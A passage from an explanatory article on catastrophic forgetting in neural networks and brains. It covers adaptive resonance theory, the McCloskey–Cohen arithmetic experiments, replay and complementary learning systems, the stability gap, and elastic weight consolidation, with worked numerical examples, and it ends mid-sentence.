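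Pre-training always reduced the total error over all the settings. With the ordinary power spectrum as input, the pre-trained network needed nearly ten times fewer new simulations to reach a given error. But with a "marked" power spectrum, which carries more information about neutrino mass, it was worse than one trained from scratch at estimating both σ8 and the neutrino mass, most clearly when it had few new simulations to learn from. This is an example of negative transfer, in which earlier training makes later learning worse.

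Massive neutrinos reduce the clumping of matter at small scales, and so does a lower σ8. Neutrinos had no mass in the standard simulations, so the network learned to infer σ8 from small-scale clumping. This worked until the new simulations added neutrino mass as a second cause. The researchers examined a network after fine-tuning on 50 of the new simulations and found that it had reassigned much of the small-scale signal to neutrino mass. The effect of that signal on its σ8 estimate had reversed. The network had to undo part of what it had learned before it could learn the new physics. This problem didn't arise with the ordinary power spectrum, because that input contains little information about neutrino mass.

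Comparing a trained network with a new one is also how the post office would detect a loss of plasticity. Here the loss affected two quantities and one kind of input, while the network as a whole learned the new simulations better than a new network did. (Early training can leave more lasting marks than this.)

In one version, the researchers protected the old knowledge completely by freezing the pre-trained weights and training a second network on the 10 outputs of the frozen network's last hidden layer. This did about as well as the other methods with fewer than 100 new simulations, but with more, even its total error was higher than that of a network trained from scratch.

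Freezing weights does not always hurt performance on a new task. *OmniCosmos* (2025) describes a network that was trained on particle collisions and then applied to problems in cosmology, where a version with most of its weights frozen did about as well as one that could change throughout. The paper takes this as evidence that what the network had learned about relations between points in a collision also applies to cosmology. Particle collisions seem further from massive neutrinos than the standard model of cosmology is, but freezing probably did less harm here because the collision data had never taught the network how to interpret small-scale clumping, so it had nothing to unlearn.

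## Adaptive resonance theory: a network that decides when to learn

In the two-weight example, training on task B spoiled the answer to task A because the weights changed without any check on whether the old answer still depended on them. Grossberg's network adds a check of this kind by changing a memory only when a new input matches it well enough. The network comes from adaptive resonance theory (ART), which Grossberg introduced in 1976 and developed with Gail Carpenter, a colleague at Boston University.

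### How competitive learning loses a category

ART grew out of a simpler method, competitive learning, which sorts inputs into categories without any correct answers to learn from. The network has feature units, each of which responds to one feature of the input, and category units. Each category unit adds up the signals from the feature units, multiplied by its weights, and the unit with the largest total wins. Only the winner learns:

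new weight = old weight + α × (feature − old weight)

This is the running average from the cold store, with one average for each feature.

Suppose there are six features, each present (1) or absent (0), and α is 1, so that the winner simply copies the input. Category 1 has the weights 111100 and category 2 has 110101. The input 011110 shares three features with category 1 and two with category 2, so category 1 wins and becomes 011110. The next input, 001111, shares three features with the new category 1 and two with category 2, so category 1 wins again and becomes 001111. Then 111100, the pattern that category 1 started with, comes back. It now shares only two features with category 1 and three with category 2, so the network puts it in the wrong category. With a smaller α, the same error would still happen, but after more inputs.

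*Normal and Amnesic Learning, Recognition, and Memory by a Neural Model* (Carpenter and Grossberg, 1993) reviews Grossberg's earlier proofs about such networks. Learning is stable if the inputs, or clusters of similar inputs, are few compared with the number of category units. With arbitrary inputs, learning can become unstable, and the network could then lose any category, including the one for your parents' faces.

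One remedy is to lower α as the network ages, like a learning-rate schedule. Carpenter and Grossberg accept that this partly works, but say it can't be the answer for a recognition system that stays plastic throughout adulthood. If a person's memory for faces followed the 1/t rule, each new colleague's face would be harder to learn than the last. The schedule also treats new and familiar inputs alike, because α depends only on the network's age. ART instead tests the input to decide when to learn.

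### What happens to one input

An input switches on some of the feature units, and they activate the category unit with the largest total, as before. But before the winner learns anything, it sends its stored pattern, called the prototype, back to the feature units through a second set of weights. The feature units then compare the prototype with the input.

They do this by what Carpenter and Grossberg call the 2/3 rule. Each feature unit can receive signals from three sources: the input, the prototype, and a general signal that goes to all the feature units. A unit becomes fully active only if two of the three are on. Before any category is active, the general signal is on, so every feature in the input becomes fully active. An active category turns the general signal off, so a feature must then be in both the input and the prototype to stay active.

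The prototype therefore cannot add a feature that the input lacks. Carpenter and Grossberg see a parallel in hearing. If noise replaces a speech sound in the middle of a word, people hear the missing sound, to the extent that the noise contains the right frequencies. If silence replaces it, they hear silence.

Next comes the vigilance test:

matched features / features in the input ≥ ρ

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the vigilance. If the input passes, the category unit and the matched features keep each other active through two-way connections. Grossberg calls this state resonance, and it lasts long enough for the slowly changing weights to learn. If the input fails, the network's orienting subsystem switches the winning category off until the input ends. The network then tries the category with the next largest total. Carpenter and Grossberg explain that this search happens much faster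 than the weights can change, so a rejected category's memory stays intact.

Grossberg explains how a network that learns only from good matches can still learn something new. If no stored category passes the test, the search ends at a spare category unit, which has no prototype to conflict with the input and can learn it from scratch.

The learning law itself is short:

change in weight = rate × gate × (signal − weight)

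The gate is the activity of the category unit, and the signal is the activity of the feature unit after matching. When the gate is zero, the weight does not change, however many other inputs the network receives. An update that happens only when some condition holds is called a gated update. Competitive learning already had a gate, since only the winner learned. ART adds a test that can disqualify the winner, and it lets the winner learn only the matched features instead of the whole input.

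Suppose a category's prototype is 111100 and the input is 111001. They share three of the input's four features, so the match is 0.75. With ρ = 0.7, the category accepts the input and its prototype shrinks to 111000. With ρ = 0.8, the category rejects the input. If no other category accepts it, a spare unit learns 111001 and the old prototype stays the same.

The sequence that defeated competitive learning does less harm here. With ρ = 0.7, category 1 accepts 011110 and shrinks from 111100 to 011100. The next input, 001111, matches only two of four features in either category, so it gets a new one. When 111100 returns, it goes back to category 1. (It shares three features with each of the first two categories, but ART also takes the size of the prototype into account, and all three of category 1's features are in the input.)

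Because the test uses a ratio, the same difference can matter in one input and not in another. Carpenter and Grossberg give the example of two patterns that have three features each and share two. The match is 2/3, so with ρ = 0.8 they go into separate categories. If the patterns share another 28 features, the match is 30/31 and both go into one category. The unshared feature then drops out of the prototype as noise.

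### What the proof covers

Carpenter and Grossberg proved that learning in ART is stable in arbitrary environments, and that it becomes unstable without the 2/3 rule. For inputs made of ones and zeros, learning is stable because the rule lets a prototype lose features but never gain any. A prototype that starts with four features can change at most three times, because an empty prototype would match nothing and fail every test. So each category must eventually stop changing. Without the rule, a prototype could gain new features and drift, as category 1 did in competitive learning. *Fuzzy ART* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen, 1991) extended stable learning to graded inputs such as shades of grey.

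Stability in this sense does not mean that the network keeps every earlier ability. Suppose the network with ρ = 0.7, whose prototype has shrunk from 111100 to 111000, receives the input 110000. Both of the input's features match, so it passes at any vigilance and the prototype shrinks to 110000. Now 111100 matches on only two features of four, and the category it founded rejects it. The network immediately gives 111100 a new category, but any name attached to the old category is lost for that input. Inputs with few features cause the most losses of this kind. A common remedy is to list the absent features as well, so that 110000 becomes 110000 001111 and every input has the same size. In this form 110000 matches the original prototype 111100 on four of its six active entries, or 0.67, and fails the test.

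The network also needs spare units. Carpenter and Grossberg say that it can create categories for novel inputs only until its memory is full. After that, an input that fits no existing category changes nothing, so the network is stable but can't learn new categories. An engineer can make the memory as large as the hardware allows, which delays the dilemma but uses more storage.

If the orienting subsystem breaks, familiar inputs still reach their categories because they need no search, but the network can't search for a better category or create a new one. Carpenter and Grossberg compare this with people who have damage around the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, who keep their older memories but have great trouble forming new ones. The symptoms are similar, but other mechanisms could also produce them.

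### Too many categories, and the order of the inputs

The main practical worry about ART is that categories multiply. Suppose a face has 20 features, the vigilance is 0.9, and a different feature is wrong each time the face appears. The first imperfect view matches on 19 features (0.95), and the prototype shrinks to those 19. The second matches on 18 (0.9) and just passes, so the prototype shrinks again. The third matches on 17 (0.85) and fails, so one face now has two categories, although no view differed from the original by more than one feature. A lower vigilance would prevent this, but it might also put two people in the same category. A very high vigilance gives nearly every input its own category, which keeps the categories stable but leaves the network with almost no ability to generalize.

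Grossberg lets the network's mistakes set the vigilance, ρ. In a version called ARTMAP, which is trained with correct answers, ρ starts low. If the network answers E when the letter is F, ρ rises until it is just above the match that caused the mistake, and the network searches for a better category. In the example above, a wrong answer based on the match of 0.75 would raise ρ to slightly more than 0.75. Categories therefore stay as broad as they can without causing errors. Grossberg says that in benchmark studies, the number of categories scales well with the complexity of the data.

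Carpenter and Grossberg report that a version of ARTMAP was right 99.5 percent of the time in deciding whether a point lies inside a circle, against 90 percent for a network trained by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the slopes for gradient descent. On a problem with two interlocking spirals, it needed 1 to 5 passes through the data, while backpropagation needed 10,000 to 20,000. These results show that ART learns fast on small problems, but the environments were fixed, so they don't test how much it forgets. Raising vigilance after mistakes also requires somebody to supply the right answers, and without them the engineer still has to guess ρ.

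Unlike an ordinary average, the categories also depend on the order in which inputs arrive. If a new network with ρ = 0.7 receives 111100, then 111001, then 011110, the first two share a category, whose prototype shrinks to 111000. Only two of the third input's four features match that prototype, so it gets its own category. If the last two inputs are swapped, 111001 gets its own category instead.

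Carpenter and Grossberg regard this dependence on training order as part of the design. They argue that the distinction between signal and noise has to depend on what the system has already learned. That is reasonable for a theory of the brain, since people with different histories sort the world differently. It is a drawback in engineering, where two copies of a network can disagree after seeing the same data in different orders. Engineers can train several copies on different orders and take a majority vote, but this multiplies the storage again.

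### Learning that ought to forget

Grossberg uses ART to explain recognition, but he thinks that learning to move follows nearly the opposite rule. On his account, to reach for a cup, the brain subtracts the arm's present position from the target position. The difference gives the direction and distance of the movement, and it is zero once the arm arrives. Grossberg calls this inhibitory matching, and mismatches drive the learning that goes with it. When a child's arm grows, the old command no longer puts the hand in the right place, and the brain uses the remaining error to correct the command.

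A vigilance test would do harm here because it would block learning from the largest errors, which need the most correction. Only one setting for the arm is right at a time, as with the temperature of the cold store, whereas a new friend's face does not make an old friend's face wrong. The argument is most convincing for calibrations like those of the arm and the cold store. Some motor learning does last, since people can usually still ride a bicycle after twenty years without riding one.

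### Gating and growth in ordinary networks

ART protects memories by gating, which stops an input from changing weights that store a different category, and by growth, which assigns unused weights to a new category. Carpenter and Grossberg contrast this with networks trained by backpropagation, which often store several rules in the same weights. Researchers have since added gating and growth to such networks, usually with separate weights for each task rather than for each category.

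Progressive networks, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2016, add a new network to learn a new task. Engineers train the first network on the first task and freeze it, so its performance on that task can't fall. They then add a second network for the second task. Its units also receive signals from the frozen network, and it can use the old features or ignore them. Unlike the second network in the cosmology experiment, it also receives the raw input.

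The drawback is that the system grows with each task. Ten tasks require ten networks and connections between all 45 pairs of them. If connecting a pair takes as many weights as one network, the system has 55 times as many weights as the original network.

Weight masks keep the size fixed. A mask is a list of the weights that a given task may use. In a method called PackNet, from 2018, the engineers train on one task, set the smallest weights to zero, retrain the remaining ones briefly and freeze them. The next task gets the weights that were set to zero and can read the frozen ones without changing them. If every task keeps half of the free weights, a network with 1,000 weights has 500 free after the first task, 250 after the second and about 31 after the fifth. Old tasks lose nothing, but each new one has less room to learn in. (A milder approach penalises changes to important weights and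 leaves them free to move.)

Both methods usually need someone to tell the program which task an input belongs to, so that it can pick the right network or mask. ART finds the category from the input itself, which helps when nobody labels the tasks. But the input doesn't always contain enough information. In the post office, a German 1 with a long upstroke may match the prototype of an American 7 well enough to pass the test. Given the correct answers, ARTMAP could create a separate category for the German 1. But if exactly the same mark means 1 in Germany and 7 in America, the network also needs to know where the envelope came from.

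### Gates on the branches of a neuron

Recent models of the brain use context in this way and place the gate on part of a neuron. Neurons receive most of their signals on branches called dendrites. In *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma*, Wilmes and Clopath (2023) argue that tight gates and limits on connection strength keep a network's activity stable but don't solve the dilemma. They propose that dendrites allow larger changes without instability because learning can be switched on in one part of a neuron and off in another.

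*Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (Onasch, Miehl and colleagues, *Neuron*, 2026) applies a similar idea to overlapping memories. Many neuroscientists think the brain stores a memory in an assembly, a group of strongly connected neurons that become active together. If two assemblies share neurons, learning the second can disrupt the connections that hold the first. In the model, each excitatory neuron has several branches, and inhibition (signals that suppress activity) varies with the context, allowing some branches to learn and protecting the others from change. The balance of excitation and inhibition at each branch determines whether its connections get stronger or weaker, and by how much (Miehl, 2025). One neuron can therefore belong to one assembly through one branch and to a second assembly through another.

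The simulated network formed overlapping assemblies without erasing earlier ones and could recall an assembly from part of its input. It could also link assemblies in different brain areas. In a task that combined sights with sounds, it distinguished images it could not have told apart by sight alone, which is the kind of help the post office needs with its ambiguous mark.

These results come from a simulation. SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from a research cluster that includes one of the model's authors, presents the model as a candidate mechanism. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) says it still needs experimental confirmation. A direct test might record from the dendrites of animals as they learn overlapping memories in two contexts, and check whether the changes fall on different branches.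 If the model is right, blocking the inhibition should make the animals forget more.

Experiments on mice do support a broader role for inhibition. In *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability*, Marcos (2026) reports that reducing inhibition in one part of the hippocampus while mice had similar experiences made them better at telling those experiences apart later, but also made their memories more prone to interference. More inhibition gave steadier memories, but similar experiences became indistinguishable. Less inhibition acts a little like higher vigilance, except that finer distinctions require more categories in ART, whereas in the mice they came with more interference. These experiments changed inhibition across a whole region, so they don't show whether the brain controls learning one branch at a time.

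## An arithmetic network that forgot its sums, and learning by replay

A standard network trained by backpropagation has no gates, so nothing protects the weights that produce its old answers when it trains on new examples. Researchers in the 1980s knew this but tended to assume the damage was mild. In 1989 two psychologists, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, measured the damage in a network that learned to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews their experiments and the decade of work that followed.

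### The ones and the twos

The network received a sum such as 1 + 3 as a pattern of ones and zeros and had to produce the answer in the same form. In a replica that Hetherington and Seidenberg built, twelve input units represent each number, with units 1 to 3 on for 0, units 2 to 4 on for 1, and so on. Four more units represent the operation. These 28 inputs feed 50 hidden units, which feed 24 output units for the two digits of the answer. In this code, 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 share six of their seven active inputs, although their answers differ.

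McCloskey and Cohen first trained their network on the 17 sums that include a 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2, and kept testing it on the first set. Within five rounds of training on the twos, its score on the ones had fallen from 100 to 20 percent. Five rounds later the score was 1 percent, and after 15 rounds the network got none of the ones right. (Since 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 belong to both sets, the zero presumably leaves them out.)

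They changed the number of hidden units and the learning rate, trained for longer on the first set, froze some of the weights and altered the target values of the outputs, but none of this solved the problem.

People forget much more gradually. In 1959 Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had people learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. After mastering the second list, people could still recall more than half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, and it lost almost the whole first list before it got anything on the second list right, even though it had input units that indicated which list to use.

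In 1990 Roger Ratcliff found the same collapse in several other types of network. He also found that more learning could make a network worse at distinguishing patterns it had studied from new ones, whereas people get better at this with study.

Hetherington and Seidenberg objected that the problem was less general than this suggested, because small changes to the training procedure gave very different results. They also questioned McCloskey and Cohen's measure, which counted a sum as forgotten if the network's output was wrong. They instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material, and found that a network that seemed to have lost everything could often recover it very quickly. French accepts this but notes that later work found cases in which the loss went deeper. The same question has come up for language models. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time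 Continual Learning* (2026) cites several studies in which models retained knowledge after they had stopped answering correctly.

### What the new gradient leaves out

The earlier network with two weights, both starting at 5, shows how the damage happens. Task A needs the weights to sum to 10, and task B needs the first weight to be 9. If the loss on B is half the squared error, its slope is (first weight − 9) for the first weight and 0 for the second. Neither slope depends on A's target of 10, so gradient descent on B would take the same steps if the right answer to A were 3 or 300. What happens to A therefore depends only on which weights the tasks share.

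Early remedies therefore tried to reduce the overlap between tasks in the network. French's method, activation sharpening, slightly raises the activity of the few most active hidden units for each input and lowers the rest, so that different inputs use different units. This reduced forgetting when there were not too many patterns to learn.

Storing memories in separate units has a drawback, because sharing units also lets a network generalise. David Rumelhart, who helped invent backpropagation for neural networks, trained a network on facts about eight living things, including a robin and a canary. He then taught it that a sparrow is a bird, while continuing to train it on the other facts. The network correctly inferred what a sparrow can do, because it represented the sparrow with nearly the same pattern of activity as the robin and the canary. If every animal had its own units, the network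 would have to learn every fact about the sparrow from scratch.

### A fast memory and a slow one

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued that the brain avoids this choice by having two memory systems. In their account, called complementary learning systems theory, the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, learns slowly and stores memories that overlap heavily. The hippocampus learns quickly and stores each episode in a small set of neurons that overlaps little with the sets used for other episodes. During rest, sleep or reminiscence, the hippocampus reactivates the episode, and the neocortex learns a little from it each time. These reactivations are mixed in with other experiences, so the old knowledge keeps getting practice.

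The neocortex has to learn slowly because each experience is a noisy sample of the world. The hippocampus can learn an episode almost at once because it stores each one separately.

McClelland and his colleagues tested the argument on Rumelhart's network. After it had learned its eight living things, they added a penguin, a bird that can swim but not fly. In one version they trained the network on the penguin alone. It learned quickly, but it began to treat other animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as if they were like penguins. Its answers about fish got slightly better, since fish swim, but its answers about birds got much worse. In the other version they mixed the penguin with all the earlier facts, at the same learning rate. The network needed many more presentations to learn about the penguin, but its knowledge of other animals hardly suffered.

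The theory also explains a pattern in amnesia. People with damage to the hippocampal system often lose memories from the period just before the damage, reaching back as far as 15 years in severe cases, but keep much older ones. They can still gradually learn skills such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror. Animal experiments allow a stricter test because researchers can choose when the damage happens. Rats whose hippocampal system was damaged within a day of learning performed at chance, while those damaged later did much better. If the brain made two copies of each memory that faded at different speeds, the copy outside the hippocampus could only weaken with time, and the later group should have done worse. Their better performance suggests that something strengthened that copy after learning.

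Recordings from sleeping animals suggest a possible mechanism. In the 1990s Matthew Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at a time in rats. Cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together when it slept afterwards in a different apparatus, but had not done so when it slept beforehand. *Forgetting in Brains and Machines* (van de Ven, 2026) describes experiments on mice in which the more strongly a group of cells replayed a pattern at rest, the better the pattern reappeared later. Silencing the cells with light during the bursts of activity in which replay occurs made the patterns reappear less well, and this effect differed between new and familiar enclosures. The silencing result strengthens the case that replay has a causal role, but the recorded cells were in the hippocampus, so the experiment does not show that the neocortex learns from replay.

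One result in French's review does not fit the theory well. Rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They took as long to readjust to 40 seconds as they had taken to adjust to 8, as if the original learning had gone. Rats that had practised both intervals together could later switch between them rapidly. The benefit of mixed practice fits the theory, but according to the theory, the hippocampus should have protected the first group's memory. Perhaps this sort of timing does not rely on the hippocampus. The first group also had only one correct interval at a time, like the temperature in the cold store, so there was little reason to keep the old one.

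### New facts that fit

The theory originally implied that the neocortex always learns arbitrary new facts slowly. Experiments that Dorothy Tse and her colleagues published in 2007 and 2011 challenged this. *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (McClelland, 2013) describes how rats spent weeks learning which flavour of food was in each of six places in an arena. The researchers then replaced two of the flavour-place pairs with new ones, which the rats learned in a single session. Two days later, the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats, and these rats still remembered both the old and new pairs. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats learned nothing measurable in one session.

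McClelland went back to Rumelhart's network and tried facts that fitted what it already knew. He taught it about a trout that swims like other fish or a cardinal that flies like other birds, each time without mixing in the old facts. It learned both quickly and with little interference, while the penguin again took longer and damaged what the network knew about other animals. The network, learning rate and training procedure were the same in all three cases, so how fast a network can safely learn a new fact depends on its existing knowledge as well as its learning rate.

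He warns that the model is far too simple to capture the details of the rat experiments. Still, it removes the apparent contradiction, because what the theory calls a slow learner can learn a fact quickly if that requires few changes to the weights that store other facts. Mixing in old examples helps most with exceptions, where the new answer conflicts with what the network would otherwise have guessed.

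### Replay in machine learning

Engineers copied the idea from the theory. In R&D World, Dharshan Kumaran, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, describes game-playing networks with a memory buffer, similar to the hippocampus, that stores recent episodes of play and mixes them into training. The best-known of these networks, which learned Atari games, stored its last million frames and trained on random samples from them. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order would teach the network about one part of the game at a time. Sampling from the buffer makes the training data more like independent draws from a fixed environment.

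In continual learning, replay usually means adding a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on new examples + loss on replayed examples

The simplest source of replayed examples is a store of real ones. The post office might keep 500 American envelopes and mix them in while training the network on German ones. Van de Ven reports that replaying a few stored samples can be enough on simple tasks made from handwritten digits, and explains that preserving an ability is easier than acquiring it. The network already classifies the old digits correctly, so the replayed ones only have to keep it doing so. But a small store may miss rare cases, such as an unusual way of writing a 4, and the network can memorise the stored examples while forgetting others like them.

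A fixed-size buffer also needs a rule for what to discard. If it keeps the latest 1,000 examples, it eventually holds none from the earliest tasks. Reservoir sampling instead gives every example so far an equal chance of being in the buffer. The nth example is added with probability 1,000/n and replaces a random one already there, so after a million examples only one new example in a thousand is added. These two rules correspond to the constant learning rate and the 1/t rule for the cold store's estimate.

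A program can also pick examples by how much they will help. *SuRe* (2025) uses surprise to choose examples to replay to a language model. *Replay on Demand* (2026) directs replay at whatever the model is forgetting. One of its experiments continued training a language model with 12 billion weights on German text. When the share of replay was fixed, a larger share reduced forgetting but also reduced how well the model adapted to German. *Replay on Demand* instead adjusted the mixture during training. It tended to sample most heavily, relative to their size, the categories of knowledge that suffered most without replay (a correlation of 0.88). A single run matched or beat the trade-off that fixed shares achieved, and no one had to choose a share in advance. This is good evidence that the choice of examples matters, although the method still needed a large pool of old text to choose from.

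### Examples the network makes up

Replay can work without stored examples. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed feeding random inputs to a trained network, recording its outputs and mixing these pairs into the next round of training. The random inputs don't resemble the original data, but the pairs record how the network behaves, which is what the engineer wants to preserve. Later methods train a second network to generate realistic imitations of old examples. Language models can write their own practice text, so they don't need a second network. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding such text eliminated forgetting in a small demonstration with no stored examples.

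The correct answers are also optional, since a program can train the new network to match the old one's outputs. Suppose the old network gave a smudged digit a 70 percent chance of being a 7 and a 30 percent chance of being a 1. The label "7" would discard the doubt, and the percentages keep it. A common penalty for departing from them is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all possible answers of

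old probability × ln(old probability / new probability)

If the new network gives the digit equal chances, the penalty is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. It is zero when the two networks agree. This penalty led to the least forgetting in the tests in *Forgetting in Language Models*, both with real old text and with text the model had written. Ordinary training on the same replayed text was only slightly worse.

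### What replay costs

Stored examples take little memory for small problems, but they can still take more than the network itself. A digit of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 bytes, so 1,000 of them take about 0.8 megabytes, twice as much as a network with 100,000 weights of four bytes each. Training time grows faster than storage. A network that learns 20 equally large tasks in turn, and replays all the earlier data each time, processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 tasks' worth of data instead of 20. Giving replay a fixed share of training limits the training time, but each old task gets a smaller part of that share as tasks accumulate.

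Privacy can rule out storing examples. The post office's envelopes carry names and addresses, and a hospital may not be allowed to keep one group of patients' scans to help train a network on the next. Generating examples avoids storing the originals but doesn't guarantee privacy, because a generator can reproduce data it has memorised. Engineers can instead record the old network's outputs on the new data and penalise departures from them during training. This requires no old inputs but is less reliable when the new inputs look very different from the old ones. Engineers can also penalise changes to the weights themselves.

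### The stability gap

Replay also leaves a problem that is easy to miss. If the two-weight network replays task A while it learns B, the slope for the first weight becomes (first weight − 9) + (sum − 10), and the slope for the second becomes (sum − 10). With a learning rate of 0.1, the answers change as follows:

| Step | A without replay (should be 10) | A with replay | B without replay (should be 9) | B with replay |
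|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 12.3 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| 75 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

With replay the network ends up solving both tasks, though it learns B more slowly and its answer to A gets worse before it gets better. A's error is zero at the start, so replay adds nothing to either slope and the first step is the same as it would be without replay. Replay begins to correct the answer to A only once that answer is wrong. Giving replay more weight in the loss does not change the first step, because its contribution is still zero.

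Researchers call such a temporary drop the stability gap. Van de Ven, Matthias De Lange and Tinne Tuytelaars identified it in work published in 2023 by testing networks throughout training instead of only at the end of each task. They found it with replay and with methods that match old outputs or penalise changes to weights. Backward transfer misses the gap because it uses only the scores from the ends of tasks. In a later experiment with photographs, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Timm Hess gave the network all the old data alongside the new, and the gap still appeared, so a bigger buffer will not remove it.

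Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found that when agents that learn by trial and reward began a new task, their performance on earlier tasks dropped substantially, then recovered partly or completely. This happened with several kinds of algorithm. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings* notes the same pattern in language models that continue their original training on new text.

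The gap seems avoidable in principle. In the two-weight network, moving the weights in a straight line from 5 and 5 to 9 and 1 keeps their sum at 10 throughout. Van de Ven reports that real networks also have a straight path, with no forgetting along it, from the old weights to weights that solve both tasks, but gradient descent doesn't follow it. He concludes that engineers need to change the optimisation method as well as the loss function.

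Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, Gradient Episodic Memory, already does something like this. It compares each step with stored examples and removes the part that would increase the loss on them. In the two-weight network, it would change the steps from the second onwards so that the first weight rose and the second fell by the same amount, keeping the answer to A at 10.4. Yet methods of this type also showed the gap in the 2023 tests. A real network computes its steps from small batches of examples, and a step that doesn't increase the loss on the stored examples may still increase it on others.

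*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) tests another method, which temporarily adjusts the gain (how strongly units respond to their inputs) when a new task makes the network's outputs uncertain. This made the gap smaller, including when the network replayed only part of the old data, but did not improve final performance. The result is evidence against the hope that networks would end up better if they did not waste effort relearning what they had just lost. A smaller gap is still valuable in a system that people use while it trains, and van de Ven points out that an attacker who controls part of the training data could exploit the drops in performance.

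### Do people have the gap too?

Someone who knows French and starts Spanish can keep taking French lessons to avoid losing it. Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's news article *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026) uses this example to introduce work by researchers at the Dutch university and KU Leuven in Belgium. They ask whether the student's French would still get worse for a while, and they searched the scientific literature for signs of such a temporary decline in people. Their article appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. A doctoral project on the question, *Temporary Forgetting*, runs from 2024 to 2029.

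Van de Ven has outlined a direct experiment in which people would train on one task until they did it well, then train on that task and a new one together, with tests of the first task along the way. A gap would appear as a dip in performance on the first task followed by a recovery, even though practice on it never stopped. The experiment would need to rule out other explanations, such as task switching and fatigue, which often make people do worse for a while. A gap would suggest that learning in the brain has something in common with gradient descent. If careful tests found none, engineers would have a reason to look for what the brain does differently.

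### A two-speed learner for games and robots

Complementary learning systems theory has also inspired methods that give an artificial learner two networks. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by a team at the University of Alberta, describes one such method, called FAME. One network, the fast learner, learns each new task. The other, the meta learner, then combines this new knowledge with its own knowledge from earlier tasks in a way designed to minimise forgetting. The team defines forgetting by how much the agent's behaviour has changed, considering only the situations it encountered in past tasks.

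A statistical test chooses the fast learner's starting point for each new task, according to the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), which interviewed the joint first authors, Hongming Zhang and Ke Sun, for *强化学习大本营新作* (2026). The fast learner can start from the meta learner, the network from the previous task or a network with random weights. The random option is there because old knowledge can hinder learning when a new task is very different, as it did for the cosmology network. On Atari games, a simplified set of Atari-style games and simulated robot-arm tasks, FAME beat baselines on average performance, forward transfer and forgetting, and its lead grew as the tasks went on. The baselines included PackNet, progressive networks and a network that started afresh for each task.

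Sun justifies having two learners by arguing that a single model can't fit an endless series of different data distributions. *Forgetting in Language Models*, by contrast, argues that a large enough single network should be able to learn new data without changing its answers to old questions, if the loss includes the old data. Both claims can be true, because the first is about an endless series and the second is about a network with spare capacity. The two-weight network can solve A and B together, but if a task C requires the second weight to be 4, no setting of the weights solves all three, even with replay. FAME's meta learner is also a single network, so a long enough series of conflicting tasks would exceed its capacity too.

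## Elastic weight consolidation: protecting the weights that matter

Replay needs old examples or a good imitation of them. The post office could instead work out which weights the American answers depend on before it throws the American envelopes away, then make those weights hard to change while the network learns German digits. The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, a team mostly at DeepMind, introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) and explain that the idea comes partly from experiments on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow and stay enlarged for months. When researchers erased the enlarged connections, the mice lost the skill.

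While a network trains on task B, EWC minimises

total loss = loss on B + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of F × (weight − old weight)²

The old weight is the weight's value at the end of training on task A, F is the weight's importance to task A, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare each term to a spring that pulls a weight back towards its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more.

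### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence is in. In this case each hypothesis is a setting of all the weights, and p(x | y) means the probability of x given y:

log p(weights | A, B) = log p(B | weights) + log p(weights | A) − a constant

The best weights for both tasks maximize the left side. The first term on the right measures how probable the weights make the correct answers in B. For a network that outputs probabilities, it is minus the ordinary loss on B. The second term contains all the information about the weights from task A. The posterior, which is the probability of each setting of the weights after task A, becomes the prior for task B. Anyone who had the full posterior could delete the data from A without losing any information about the weights.

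Nobody can store a probability for every combination of a million weights, so EWC approximates the posterior with a separate bell curve (a Gaussian) for each weight, centred on its old value. The more precisely the data from A determine a weight, the narrower its curve. Minus the logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, ½ × (1/variance) × (weight − old weight)², plus a constant. Adding up the parabolas gives the penalty. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) explains that 1/variance is F times the number of examples in A, but EWC replaces that number with λ, which an engineer tunes.

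The Kalman filter likewise let uncertainty set how far the cold store's estimate moved, and EWC does this for each weight separately.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and training on task A leaves them at 1 and 0, with importances of 10 and 0.1. Moving them raises A's loss by ½[10(w₁ − 1)² + 0.1w₂²]. Task B's loss is half the squared distance from (w₁, w₂) to (0, 1). Plain training on B ends at (0, 1) and raises A's loss by 5.05, of which 5 comes from the change in w₁.

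With the penalty, the total loss is lowest where

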